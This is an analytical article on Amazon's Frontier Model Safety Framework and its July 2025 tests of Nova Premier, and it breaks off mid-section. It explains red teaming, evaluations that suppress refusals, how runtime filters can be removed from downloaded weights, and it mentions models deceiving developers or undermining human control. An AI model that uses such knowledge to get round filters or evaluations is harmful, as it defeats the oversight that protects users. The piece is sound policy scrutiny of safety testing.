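# Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and its record with the Nova models

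## Amazon's AI models and the safety promise it made in Seoul

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets out when the company will hold back one of its own AI models as too dangerous to release, and what it will disclose about its tests. Amazon published the Framework in February 2025 to meet a deadline it had accepted nine months earlier at an international summit in Seoul. A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, able to write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The policy covers three dangers. Such a model might guide an amateur through making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, enable a moderately skilled hacker to find and exploit new security holes, or do AI research with no people involved, which would speed the arrival of more dangerous models. The policy applies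 only to models that Amazon develops itself, not to the many models from other companies that it sells through its cloud business.

### The Nova models and where they rank

Most of Amazon's own models carry the name Nova. Amazon began selling the first of them on 3 December 2024 through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova foundation models available today in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) lists Micro, which handles only text; Lite and Pro, which also take in images and video; Canvas, which makes pictures; and Reel, which makes video.

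Customers reach Nova through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Their programs send requests to a model on Amazon's servers and get answers back, but customers never hold the model itself. Amazon can therefore screen both requests and answers, and can withdraw a model altogether. Alongside Nova, Bedrock offers Meta's Llama, Mistral's models, and Claude, made by Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor. At the Nova launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's own staff used all of these models, and Fortune (2024) described Nova as likely the cheapest option on Bedrock.

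A larger model, Nova Premier, followed on 30 April 2025. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) also recommends it as a "teacher" for distillation, a technique in which developers train a small, cheap model on a bigger one's answers. (The documentation page AWS's *Nova Premier* has 31 October 2025 as the launch date. The April announcement dates from the day itself and is the better guide. The gap matters, because Amazon's published safety results for Premier date from July 2025, after the first date and before the second.)

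In December 2025 Amazon (2025) announced four Nova 2 models: Lite, Pro, Omni and the speech model Sonic. It released Pro and Omni only as previews for a limited set of customers, rather than making them generally available to all. It also launched Nova Forge, a service that lets companies train their own variants from partly finished Nova models. By October 2026 Amazon counted more than 50,000 Nova customers, though this count does not measure how much each one uses the models. Amazon has named Cisco, Siemens, Sumo Logic and Trellix among the users of Nova 2.

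By then Amazon had shrunk the Nova range. According to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), AWS set September 2026 as the last month for Premier, Canvas and Reel, and employees said those three and Omni were in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning they were still supported but got little new development. Amazon moved the resources to a group called Frontier Model Research, led by the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that the company had "quit a race it never led". In its October 2026 guide to the range, Amazon called Nova Pro, a name from the first batch of models, its most capable multimodal model.

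Constantin's phrase fits the reception of the models in 2025. Premier was Amazon's best model at the time, but Neowin titled its article *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model*. Nova 2 fared somewhat better. *Amazon Steps Forward*, a review of the December launch, said that Amazon's models had become more competitive and that their main attraction was performance for the price.

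The best evidence for 2026 comes from Amazon. On 1 December Abbeel's group released Ergo, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download. Amazon (2026) compared it with rivals on software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of training. Ergo solved 65.4% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 80.8%. The best rival with downloadable weights, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 58.6%. The gap to the leaders was much wider on the longest tasks, where Ergo solved 20.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%. Amazon built this test and chose to publish it, so it has probably not exaggerated the gap. Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models on both sets of tasks, and it scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 and Astra on one public coding benchmark, DeepSWE. A fair summary is that Amazon has trailed the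 leaders throughout, but by the end of 2026 was competing for first place among open models.

A model's rank affects whether the Seoul promises cover it, because the signatories defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, Nova may never have qualified, and Amazon could have argued that its promises did not yet apply to anything it sold. It has not done so. AWS advertised the first Nova models as delivering "frontier intelligence", and Amazon later tested Premier under the Framework.

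### What Amazon signed in May 2024

The British and South Korean governments hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), David Zapolsky, then Amazon's general counsel and head of public policy, agreed that companies should "provide transparency about how they are managing potential risks of frontier models".

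The policy archive AGORA reproduces the commitments, which run to eight numbered paragraphs, in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). At their core, each company undertook to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether a model had crossed one and how close it had come. Companies also promised to explain how they had chosen their thresholds, to take input from trusted outsiders such as their home governments, and to give specific examples of situations that would count as intolerable. The signatories accepted that it "should be possible" for anyone to work out whether a model has crossed a threshold.

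Companies also agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that the remaining risk, after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a strong promise, but it is weakened because the company that wants to sell the model also makes the assessment. The promise covers both development and deployment, but not every signatory included both in its own policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment in Amazon's, but none for halting development.

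The signatories agreed to report publicly on how they carry out these commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They agreed to share those details privately with trusted bodies such as their governments. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so. A separate list of good practices in the same document includes internal and external red teaming and public reporting of what models can and cannot do.

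The commitments are voluntary, and the signatories named no inspector and no penalty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them on the day but added that governments would obviously have to follow up with regulation. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit in the series, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Amazon did so on time, and the opening paragraph of its Framework cites its endorsement of the Seoul commitments as the reason for writing it. Four more companies eventually signed, which brought the total to twenty. By METR's count of December 2025, twelve had published a framework. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Mistral AI and Zhipu among six signatories that had not. Amazon is therefore in the majority that at least published the document they promised. In its Framework, Amazon thanks METR for feedback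 on the draft.

### How a company looks for dangerous abilities

Amazon's Framework lists three methods for testing whether a model has crossed a threshold and states that one test alone will usually not be enough.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer marks. Nova Premier, for example, scored 87.4% on MMLU, a widely used exam of undergraduate-level knowledge. A benchmark for dangerous knowledge works the same way, with questions on topics such as handling pathogens. Benchmarks are inexpensive and repeatable, and they allow direct comparison between models. They are much weaker evidence of what a person could do with a model's help, since a model may do very well on a written microbiology exam and still be a poor guide for someone working in a laboratory.

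In red teaming, experts play the attacker. A chemist might pose as a farmer, ask a model harmless questions about pesticides, and steer the conversation towards a nerve agent over twenty messages. If the model starts to give usable steps, the chemist reports it. Amazon uses its own staff, outside vendors, specialist firms and academics for this work. The results depend heavily on how skilled the attackers are and how much time they have, so a short exercise that finds no problems offers little reassurance.

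An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. For example, forty volunteers with no training in biology might each write a plan for growing a harmless microbe, half using only the internet and half using the internet and the model. If independent graders give the first group an average of 30 points out of 100 and the second group 45, the model's uplift is 15 points. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to Amazon's CBRN threshold, which concerns the help a model adds beyond "other publicly available research or tools". It is also slow and expensive, and in small groups a few unusually able volunteers can skew the result.

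Any of these methods can serve two purposes, and much of the later argument about Amazon's record depends on the difference between them. A maximal capability evaluation is meant to find the most a model can do in a dangerous field. A safeguards evaluation comes afterwards and tests whether the protections on the model work. In a maximal capability evaluation for hacking, testers ask the model to find a flaw in some server software and write a program that exploits it. They give it every advantage, including good tools and many attempts, and arrange for as few refusals as they can, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the job. In a safeguards evaluation, the testers switch the protections on and hire people to try to trick the model into producing the same exploit.

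The Framework's first test is whether a model has reached a critical capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which Amazon commits not to deploy it without added safeguards. The second is whether those safeguards are good enough. The Framework therefore allows Amazon to sell a model that has crossed a threshold if its safeguards are good enough. Some safeguards are built in through training. Others are runtime filters, separate systems that screen a hosted model's inputs and outputs. These filters work as long as the model stays on Amazon's servers, but anyone who downloads the weights of a model such as Ergo can run it without them.

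### Releases and documents, May 2024 to December 2026

A threshold report, in the list below, is a published account of how Amazon tested one model against the Framework's three thresholds.

- 21 May 2024: Amazon signs the Seoul commitments.
- 3 December 2024: Amazon releases the first Nova models.
- February 2025: Amazon publishes the Framework.
- 30 April 2025: Nova Premier reaches general availability.
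- July 2025: Amazon publishes a threshold report on Nova Premier.
- 2 December 2025: Amazon launches Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic, with Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni in preview.
- January 2026: Amazon publishes a threshold report on Nova 2 Lite.
- June 2026: Amazon gives a warning about Anthropic's models.
- July 2026: Business Insider reports that Amazon is winding down most of the Nova line.
- September 2026: Nova Premier, Canvas, Reel and the first Sonic reach their end-of-life dates on Bedrock.
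- By 22 October 2026: Nova 2.5 Sonic joins the range.
- 1 December 2026: Amazon releases Ergo with open weights.

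## What the Framework commits Amazon to do

Five of the Framework's eight pages contain its promises about dangerous models. The last three describe Amazon's general security practices, such as background checks on staff and controls on data centre access. The main promise, on the first page, is that Amazon will not deploy a frontier model of its own that exceeds certain risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place". How tightly this binds the company depends on where the thresholds lie, who decides whether a model has crossed one, and what counts as an appropriate safeguard.

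### The three thresholds

Amazon sets one critical capability threshold for each of the three dangers.

- CBRN weapons proliferation: the model can give "expert-level, interactive instruction". The instruction must provide "material uplift" over other publicly available research or tools, enough for someone with no expertise in the subject "to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon".
- Offensive cyber operations: the model gives material uplift, again over what is already public, to "a moderately skilled actor". With this help, the person could find "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and also "automate the development and exploitation" of them.
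- Automated AI research and development: the model can take the place of human researchers, "fully automating the research, development, and deployment of frontier models". The models it builds must be ones that "will pose severe risk", for example by speeding up work on enhanced CBRN weapons or hacking methods.

Amazon says in a footnote that uplift studies can measure "uplift", but it does not define "material". In the earlier example, where volunteers scored 30 points without the model and 45 with it, Amazon could therefore call the 15-point gain material or immaterial without contradicting its own text. Its rivals have the same problem with "significant" and "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Amazon belongs, concedes in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that this ambiguity leaves each developer to judge how much uplift is acceptable, which makes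 companies hard to compare.

A second difficulty is that the other public tools used for comparison keep improving. Suppose that two years after the first trial, free tools have raised the unaided score from 30 to 50, and a new Amazon model raises it to 60. The uplift has shrunk from 15 points to 10, yet a novice with the new model scores twice as high as an unaided novice did in the first trial. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost". As of May 2025, OpenAI avoided it by measuring against the tools of 2021 and Anthropic by measuring against the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was public at the time. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Forum warns that a moving baseline can let in "risk creep", but adds that a fixed one could hold back a careful company while less careful ones press ahead.

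The moving baseline is especially lenient for Amazon. The Framework's example of an existing tool is internet search, but the wording could easily cover other companies' chatbots and downloadable models. If it does, a company that trails the leaders will rarely produce a model that adds much to what is already available, however dangerous that model would have looked a few years earlier.

The word "reliably" makes the test depend on results, not just knowledge. A model that explains a synthesis correctly does not meet the test if the novice still fails in the lab or cannot get the ingredients. This is reasonable, since many people who know roughly how a weapon works could never build one. But Amazon does not say what success rate counts as reliable. Few people would call a model reliable if it gave each novice a one-in-ten chance of success, but if ten novices tried independently, the chance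 that at least one succeeded would be about 65%.

Two smaller wording choices also narrow the CBRN threshold. Amazon wrote "produce and deploy", whereas the consensus wording that the Frontier Model Forum drew from its members' policies is "obtain, produce, or deploy". Read strictly, Amazon's threshold would not cover a model that taught novices to make a nerve agent but not to release it. The threshold also covers only help to non-experts. Amazon has no equivalent of the further level that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each had for models that help trained specialists or state programmes build something worse.

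### Helping with one weapon type out of four

Suppose Amazon runs four trials of a new model, one each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each trial, novices write an attack plan with or without the model, and experts score it out of 100. The model raises the average score from 30 to 50 in the chemical trial, but the average stays at 30 in the other three. The mean gain over the four trials is only 5 points. Has the model crossed the CBRN threshold?

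A model that gives enough help with chemical weapons should cross the threshold even if it fails to help with the other three types. Amazon wrote "a CBRN weapon", and a chemical weapon is one. The text doesn't require a model to help with all four types, and it has no rule for averaging them. The threshold's purpose supports the same reading, since an attacker needs only one weapon. Amazon's staff seem to have read it this way in 2025. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues refer to the CBRN threshold "for biological threats", which makes sense only if a model can cross it through biology alone.

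A later Amazon report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), fits that reading less well. It places the model below "the overall CBRN threshold" although a study had found a meaningful gain for radiological weapons. The word "overall" does not appear in the threshold. If it means that Amazon weighs the four weapon types together, the average could hide strong help with one of them, as it hides the 20 points above. It may only mean that the radiological gain did not meet some other part of the threshold's wording.

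The hypothetical chemical model could fall short in the same way. A gain of 20 points is good evidence of uplift, but a better plan on paper does not show that the novices could reliably make the chemical and release it. One weapon type is enough to cross the threshold, but these four trials do not settle whether this model has crossed it. Amazon would need a further test, perhaps one in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure of similar difficulty. If Amazon decides that the model has crossed the threshold, its senior leadership must approve the safeguards before launch. Otherwise, Amazon can launch it with or without a filter for questions about chemical weapons.

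### Moderately skilled hackers and full automation

Amazon's example of a moderately skilled actor is someone with an "undergraduate level understanding of offensive cyber activities". A complete beginner needs far more help than a security student to find the same flaw, so a threshold based on helping beginners takes a more capable model to reach. Krishna and colleagues, writing about Nova 2 Lite, introduce the cyber threshold in terms of a "non-expert" but give their result in terms of "moderately skilled actors". Under the "non-expert" wording, Amazon could clear a model that the Framework's own wording would catch, though the difference looks like loose drafting.

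The cyber threshold also joins two abilities with "and", so a model must help its user both discover new flaws and automate the attacks that exploit them. On a strict reading, a model that only turned known flaws into working attacks would not cross it, even if it did so very quickly and for anyone. The Framework doesn't define "high-value" either. Other companies in METR's comparison of policies have tried to be more specific. Meta's threshold concerns flaws in popular software that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. The AI start-up Magic describes an attacker with a computer science undergraduate's skill, three months and $1 million of computing, who gains a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. These descriptions are clearer than Amazon's, but a tester would still struggle to turn them into an experiment.

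The threshold for automated research is the hardest of the three to reach. The model must "fully" replace human researchers and take over research, development and deployment. If a few engineers still chose the experiments and approved each training run, Amazon could say that the model had not reached the threshold, even if a year's work now took a month. Amazon has no earlier level at which it must act, whereas METR's comparison shows that competitors set their first warning level much earlier. Anthropic's was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and OpenAI's was a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

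None of the three thresholds concerns a model that resists its operators. Google DeepMind's policy includes an exploratory level for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control, but Amazon's covers only misuse by people and automated AI research that could accelerate uncontrollably.

### From the first test to the launch decision

Amazon takes its names for the tests from a brief cited in a footnote to the Framework, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. In that brief, a maximal capability evaluation normally comes after developers have taught the model to follow instructions and before they add safety guardrails, because the model is most capable at that point. Testers may train it further on the task, refine their prompts and connect it to other software. They should have a particular attacker in mind, such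 as a thief who has stolen the weights but has little computing power to retrain them, rather than one with unlimited resources.

In its own, shorter description, Amazon says it will run these evaluations "to determine the outer bounds" of a model's dangerous abilities, during training as well as before deployment. Amazon does not mention there that it will switch off refusals, although the footnoted brief implies it. In the policies that METR compared, Anthropic explicitly committed to testing models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and OpenAI to using a version that almost never refuses.

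If the evaluation shows that a model has reached a threshold, Amazon must add two kinds of protection. Safety Measures stop users from getting the model to use the dangerous ability. They include removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and runtime filters. Security Measures stop outsiders from stealing the weights or disabling the guardrails. Amazon then runs the safeguards evaluation. If the protections are inadequate, it must not deploy the model until it has found better ones. The only example it gives of an adequate protection is one that prevents "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors", so a filter that attackers occasionally get past might still pass.

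The team that ran the tests must report any result past a threshold to Amazon's senior leadership. Amazon names three recipients: the senior vice president in charge of the team that develops the model, the chief security officer, and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews the safeguards plan, approves the safeguards, and reads the safeguards evaluation "as part of a go/no-go decision". Amazon does not specify which leader makes the final decision. One of the three recipients runs the team that wants to ship the model, and the Framework sets up no separate body to question the launch. OpenAI, by contrast, had an internal Safety Advisory Group that made recommendations before OpenAI's leadership decided.

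This chain starts only when the testers conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. Results below that level go through what Amazon calls its "launch processes", with no named reviewer. The words "material" and "reliably" therefore matter most early on, when the evaluation team decides whether the executives will hear of a problem.

### Six promises an outsider can check

Much of this procedure happens in private. Six of Amazon's promises should leave some trace outside the company:

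1. Amazon tests its frontier models for the three dangers before deployment, with both a maximal capability evaluation and a safeguards evaluation.
2. It uses several kinds of test, both automated and manual. The Framework lists benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies.
3. It does not deploy a model that has reached a threshold until it has put appropriate safeguards in place.
4. It re-tests a deployed model before any major update that could "meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities".
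5. It publishes information about the safety evaluation in connection with the launch of a frontier model.
6. It revisits the Framework at least once a year and updates it as necessary.

Promise 5 is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether Amazon has published the document. Promises 1, 2 and 4 are hard to check without it, because an outsider normally cannot tell a model that Amazon tested in private from one that it never tested. Promise 3 is the most important of the six and the hardest to check. Outsiders can catch Amazon breaking it only if Amazon announces that a model has reached a threshold, or someone else tests the model and shows that it has. An unchanged Framework does not prove that Amazon skipped the review in promise 6, because the company could have reviewed the text, decided that it needed no changes and published nothing.

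Promise 2 is also less binding than it looks. Amazon commits to "a range of evaluation approaches," which it says includes the three methods. Someone could read this as a promise to use all three on every model, but a lenient reader would accept a benchmark and a red-teaming exercise without an uplift study, because those cover both automated and manual evaluation.

### What the text leaves open

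All six promises depend on the term "frontier model", which Amazon never defines. Under the Seoul definition, Amazon could argue that a cheap or mid-range Nova model was exempt. But in the Premier report, Krishna and colleagues at Amazon write that the Framework requires assessments of "every release" before deployment, and the Nova 2 Lite report repeats this. The phrase is not in the Framework, and a technical report cannot amend a company policy. The wording is still good evidence of how Amazon's safety team understood the policy, and a fair standard for judging later releases. Other companies wrote their scope into the policy itself. OpenAI's policy covered every frontier model the company planned to release, large changes such as publishing a model's weights, and smaller distilled models that proved unexpectedly capable.

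The word "deploy" is nearly as loose. Amazon sometimes writes that it will not deploy a model and sometimes that it will not "publicly" deploy or release one. General availability clearly counts, but a limited preview for chosen customers might not, even though one of those customers could be careless or malicious.

The Framework also leaves the timing and content of publication open. Amazon promises to publish "information about the frontier model evaluation" "in connection with" a launch, in documents such as the service cards that accompany its models. A detailed report on launch day would satisfy this, but one paragraph three months later arguably would too. OpenAI's policy was more demanding on content, committing the company to disclose the scope of the testing, the results in each risk category and the reasons for the decision to deploy.

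Amazon has not committed to using outside evaluators for any given model. The Framework describes its work with specialist firms and academics on red teaming but does not require it. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme in which AI companies describe how they manage risk, Amazon similarly writes that it uses independent expertise "where appropriate". It did bring in both METR and Nemesys Insights for Nova Premier and again for Nova 2 Lite. Anthropic's policy, by comparison, called for an outside party to review about once a year whether the company had followed its own procedures.

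The largest gap is that no test result obliges Amazon to stop training a model, although it promises to test models during training. Krishna and colleagues describe the consequence of crossing a threshold as "additional safeguards or a pause in deployment". Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. METR gives two reasons why development matters: a dangerous model is worth stealing even before release, and some faults, such as a model deceiving its developers, may be detectable only during training. Amazon partly addresses the first by promising Security Measures as soon as a model reaches a threshold, whether or not a launch is near.

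A bar on deployment does not help with automated research, because a model that can replace AI researchers would be used inside the company that built it. Amazon could keep such a model off the market, comply with the Framework, and still use the model to build more dangerous successors, which is the danger the threshold describes. The bar suits the CBRN and cyber thresholds well, because the people who would misuse those models are mostly outside Amazon.

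### The case for flexible wording

There are good reasons for some of this looseness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the alternatives. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but smaller models can be dangerous and many large ones are harmless. Another option is to limit the risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they specify an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those regulators have long accident records and understand how aircraft fail, while AI developers have neither advantage. The Forum's compromise, which most companies have adopted, is to describe in words what the model can do.

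Numerical thresholds can also be misleading. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a test it had built itself. Anyone can check that figure against the published result, but it measures how often a model refuses, and is a poor guide to how much harm the model could help with once someone gets past the refusals. A promise to stay below a benchmark score would have the opposite problem, since a harmless model might pass that score within a year. Wording such as Amazon's more directly addresses what a person could do with the model's help.

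However, the Frontier Model Forum argues in the same brief that companies should set thresholds in advance, because safety decisions otherwise become ad hoc and because outsiders can hold a company to a threshold it has already set. A threshold loses much of that benefit if its key word is defined only after the results are in. The Seoul signatories had also accepted that it should be possible to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a critic outside the industry, is blunter. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that published safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The institute was describing five other developers, whose frameworks it considered fuller than before, but each of those criticisms fits Amazon's text.

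Amazon could have made a stricter commitment while keeping the general wording. Before each round of tests, it could have written down what result would count as material for that model, such as a gain of 15 points in any one of the four weapon types, and then published that figure with the results. This would not have required a permanent threshold or a theory of catastrophic risk.

The state of the science also explains only some of the gaps. It is hard to say how much uplift is too much, and a company that admits this deserves some patience. But defining which models the policy covers, setting a date for publishing results, and naming the person who makes the final decision are not hard.

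## Nova Premier, April to July 2025: the first test against the Framework

Nova Premier was the first model for which Amazon published results under the Framework. On 30 April 2025, AWS made it generally available and Amazon published a technical report that included about a page on dangerous capabilities. Amazon published the threshold report 68 days later, on 7 July. Both times it concluded that Premier was below all three critical capability thresholds and safe to release. The July report contains far more of the evidence, some of which is less reassuring than Amazon's conclusion.

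### What customers could read on launch day

In the launch report, Amazon (2025) compared Premier with Nova Pro and three rival models on more than a dozen ordinary benchmarks, with margins of error for many of the scores. For dangerous capabilities, it listed the tests it had run in each area, including tests of pathogen knowledge, but gave no scores. It named Nemesys Insights and METR as outside assessors and stated that Premier was below each threshold.

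Amazon also described red teaming by outsiders. The Gomes Group worked on chemistry, Nemesys on threats to nuclear facilities and Deloitte on biological weapons. Neither the April report nor the July one includes any results from this work. Amazon wrote that Deloitte had tested "an LLM's" scientific knowledge, which leaves it unclear whether the model was Premier.

On 30 April, Amazon met the literal wording of its promise to publish information about its evaluation "in connection with" a launch, though with little detail, by giving a list of tests and a verdict. The July report alone would not have kept the promise, except on a very generous reading, because the point of publishing at launch is to let people judge a model before they build on it, and customers had already been paying for Premier for more than two months. That report did disclose more than Amazon had strictly committed to.

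In April Amazon had already named the biology benchmarks, AI research tasks and two outside assessors that appear in the July report, so the gap does not mean that it tested the model late. Krishna and colleagues, who wrote the July report, do not date their tests, but their reference list shows that they were still consulting sources on 23 June.

In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, Amazon said that internal and external customers had used Premier in a private beta for four to five weeks before general availability. It also said it had run evaluations to reduce risks between the beta and the full release, but did not specify whether these included the tests for the three thresholds. If they did, some outside companies had the model before Amazon knew the results. Amazon could argue that a private beta is not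 deployment, because testers are not allowed to pass the model on to their own users.

### Biology and chemistry benchmarks

Amazon ran four public benchmarks for the CBRN threshold. A score of 1 would mean that the model got everything right.

| Benchmark | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 0.63 | 0.66 |
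| ProtocolQA | 108 questions that ask how to correct an error planted in a laboratory procedure | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 samples in which the model must find and fix a mistake in its own words | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Krishna and colleagues call the gains on the two knowledge tests "modest but reliable". The gains are modest, but their reliability is doubtful. By the standard formula Amazon used in its launch report, each chemistry score has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, which is more than the 3-point gain. On the biology test, the margin is about the same size as the 2-point gain. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might show a firmer difference, but the July report gives no margins of error for any of these scores.

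The gains on laboratory procedures are larger and matter more, because a novice who wants to make something dangerous can look up facts but has much more trouble working out why an experiment failed. Premier's score on ProtocolQA rose by 14 points, and its score on BioLP-Bench more than doubled. Krishna and colleagues write that the ProtocolQA gain cut errors in the order of steps by about a third, but the share of all questions the model got wrong fell by about a fifth, from 66% to 52%. Premier still failed most questions on both tests.

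It's hard to tell what these results imply for the threshold, because Amazon had set no score that would count as worrying. Krishna and colleagues note that Premier's knowledge scores fall within the range typical of leading models, which they put at 40 to 90%, but almost any model would fit a range that wide. They don't report how human experts do on the same questions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests expert performance as a natural reference point. By that standard, if novices using the model still do much worse than experts on a key technical task, the task probably remains an obstacle for them.

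The same guidance describes a cheaper method, which is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. This can clear a model that scores lower than the old one or about the same. Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on all four tests, and Nova Pro had gone on sale before the Framework existed. (Amazon later used Premier's own scores as a baseline for Nova 2 Lite, in Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026).)

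### The Nemesys study

For the human-scored part of the CBRN test, Nemesys Insights chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. It left out any question that appeared word for word in the WMDP benchmark. Three experts scored each of Premier's responses from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety, without knowing how the others had scored it.

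Premier refused 17% of the 120 prompts, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts that a model should definitely not respond to. Krishna and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 61%, the share of these prompts that Premier answered directly. This implies that the experts had put about 72 prompts in this category.

Premier's direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Their average safety risk was 4.2, where lower is safer. From what Krishna and colleagues call a "limited exploratory analysis", Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely displayed" an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the CBRN threshold for biological threats.

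Nemesys found that Premier had one of the things a model would need to cross the threshold. This does not show that Premier stayed below the threshold, because it may have met the other requirements too. A model must also teach interactively, add material uplift beyond public tools, and enable a non-expert to reliably make and use a weapon. Expert grading of responses to 120 single prompts does not directly measure any of these. Perhaps Nemesys also meant that Premier fell short on these other requirements, but Krishna and colleagues report no evidence that it did.

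The Nemesys study also wasn't an uplift study as Amazon's Framework defines the term. As Krishna and colleagues describe it, experts graded a model's answers, and there was no control group or group of users. Yet Amazon wrote in April that it had conducted "uplift studies" with Nemesys, and in July it again listed uplift studies among its methods. Amazon may have run a controlled trial and left it out of both reports, but the simpler explanation is that it used the term loosely.

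An answer that scores 8.7 for accuracy might add nothing to what a patient person could find with a search engine, or it might save that person six months. Without a control group of people attempting the same task unaided, nobody can tell which, so the verdict could be wrong in either direction. The Framework may not oblige Amazon to run an uplift study on every model, but Amazon chose the word "uplift" for the threshold, and this was its only chance to measure uplift for Premier.

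The best argument for Amazon's conclusion, which Krishna and colleagues don't make, is that Premier was weaker than models the public could already use. In Amazon's launch figures, it scored 57.1% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 71.4%. If those models count as existing public tools, Premier probably added little to them. I think this is a strong reason to believe Amazon's conclusion was right, but the argument is weaker if the other models refused harmful requests more often than Premier did. Premier answered about six in ten of the prompts that experts wanted it to refuse, and Amazon published no comparable figure for the other models.

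The Nemesys study dealt only with biology, and the other CBRN scores are for biology and chemistry. Krishna and colleagues report no separate result for radiological or nuclear weapons, even though a model can cross the threshold by helping with any one weapon type.

### Hacking tests without an outside reviewer

In the cyber tests, Premier clearly outscored Nova Pro on a collection of public question sets about security. Amazon then gave both models forty capture-the-flag challenges, staged exercises in which the solver has to break into a practice system and recover a hidden piece of text. The two models' scores on these were nearly the same. Krishna and colleagues conclude that greater knowledge "did not translate" into a greater ability to carry out attacks.

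Amazon published charts of these results but no exact figures. The axis on Krishna and colleagues' chart of the challenges stops at 0.20, so neither model solved more than eight of the forty. Stanford's index entry lists Premier's score as about 0.80, which would be alarming but is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps copied from its score on the knowledge questions. Amazon scored only one response per challenge, a modest effort for a test meant to find the most a model can do.

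Krishna and colleagues also describe six individual attempts. Premier solved one simple puzzle without help. In the other five, it recognised the problem and outlined a sensible approach but did not reach a working solution. Content filters blocked one of these attempts before it finished. Krishna and colleagues attribute several of the others to "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge", meaning that Premier's safety training held it back.

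Amazon's own security staff did the human testing. They guided Premier through writing malicious software and asked it to look in old versions of open-source programs for flaws that the maintainers had since fixed. Of all the tests in the report, the second most closely matches the wording of the cyber threshold, which concerns discovering new vulnerabilities. Krishna and colleagues don't disclose how many flaws Premier found. They report that the model showed "capable guardrails", because it deflected requests or triggered filters when the discussion became advanced, and that the security teams judged it to meet the requirements.

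No outsider reviewed this part. The Framework doesn't require outside evaluators, and Amazon's teams may well have been as skilled as any firm it could have hired. But the testers were professionals, while the threshold concerns what a moderately skilled person could do with the model. In April Amazon wrote that its security experts had conducted uplift studies here too, but the July report, as with biology, describes no comparison between people with and without the model.

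### Automated research and the simulations

For the third threshold, Amazon used RE-Bench, a suite of machine-learning engineering tasks that METR developed. Each task gives a model some unfinished code, a limited budget of computing and a goal, and leaves it to work alone. Krishna and colleagues describe three of Premier's attempts:

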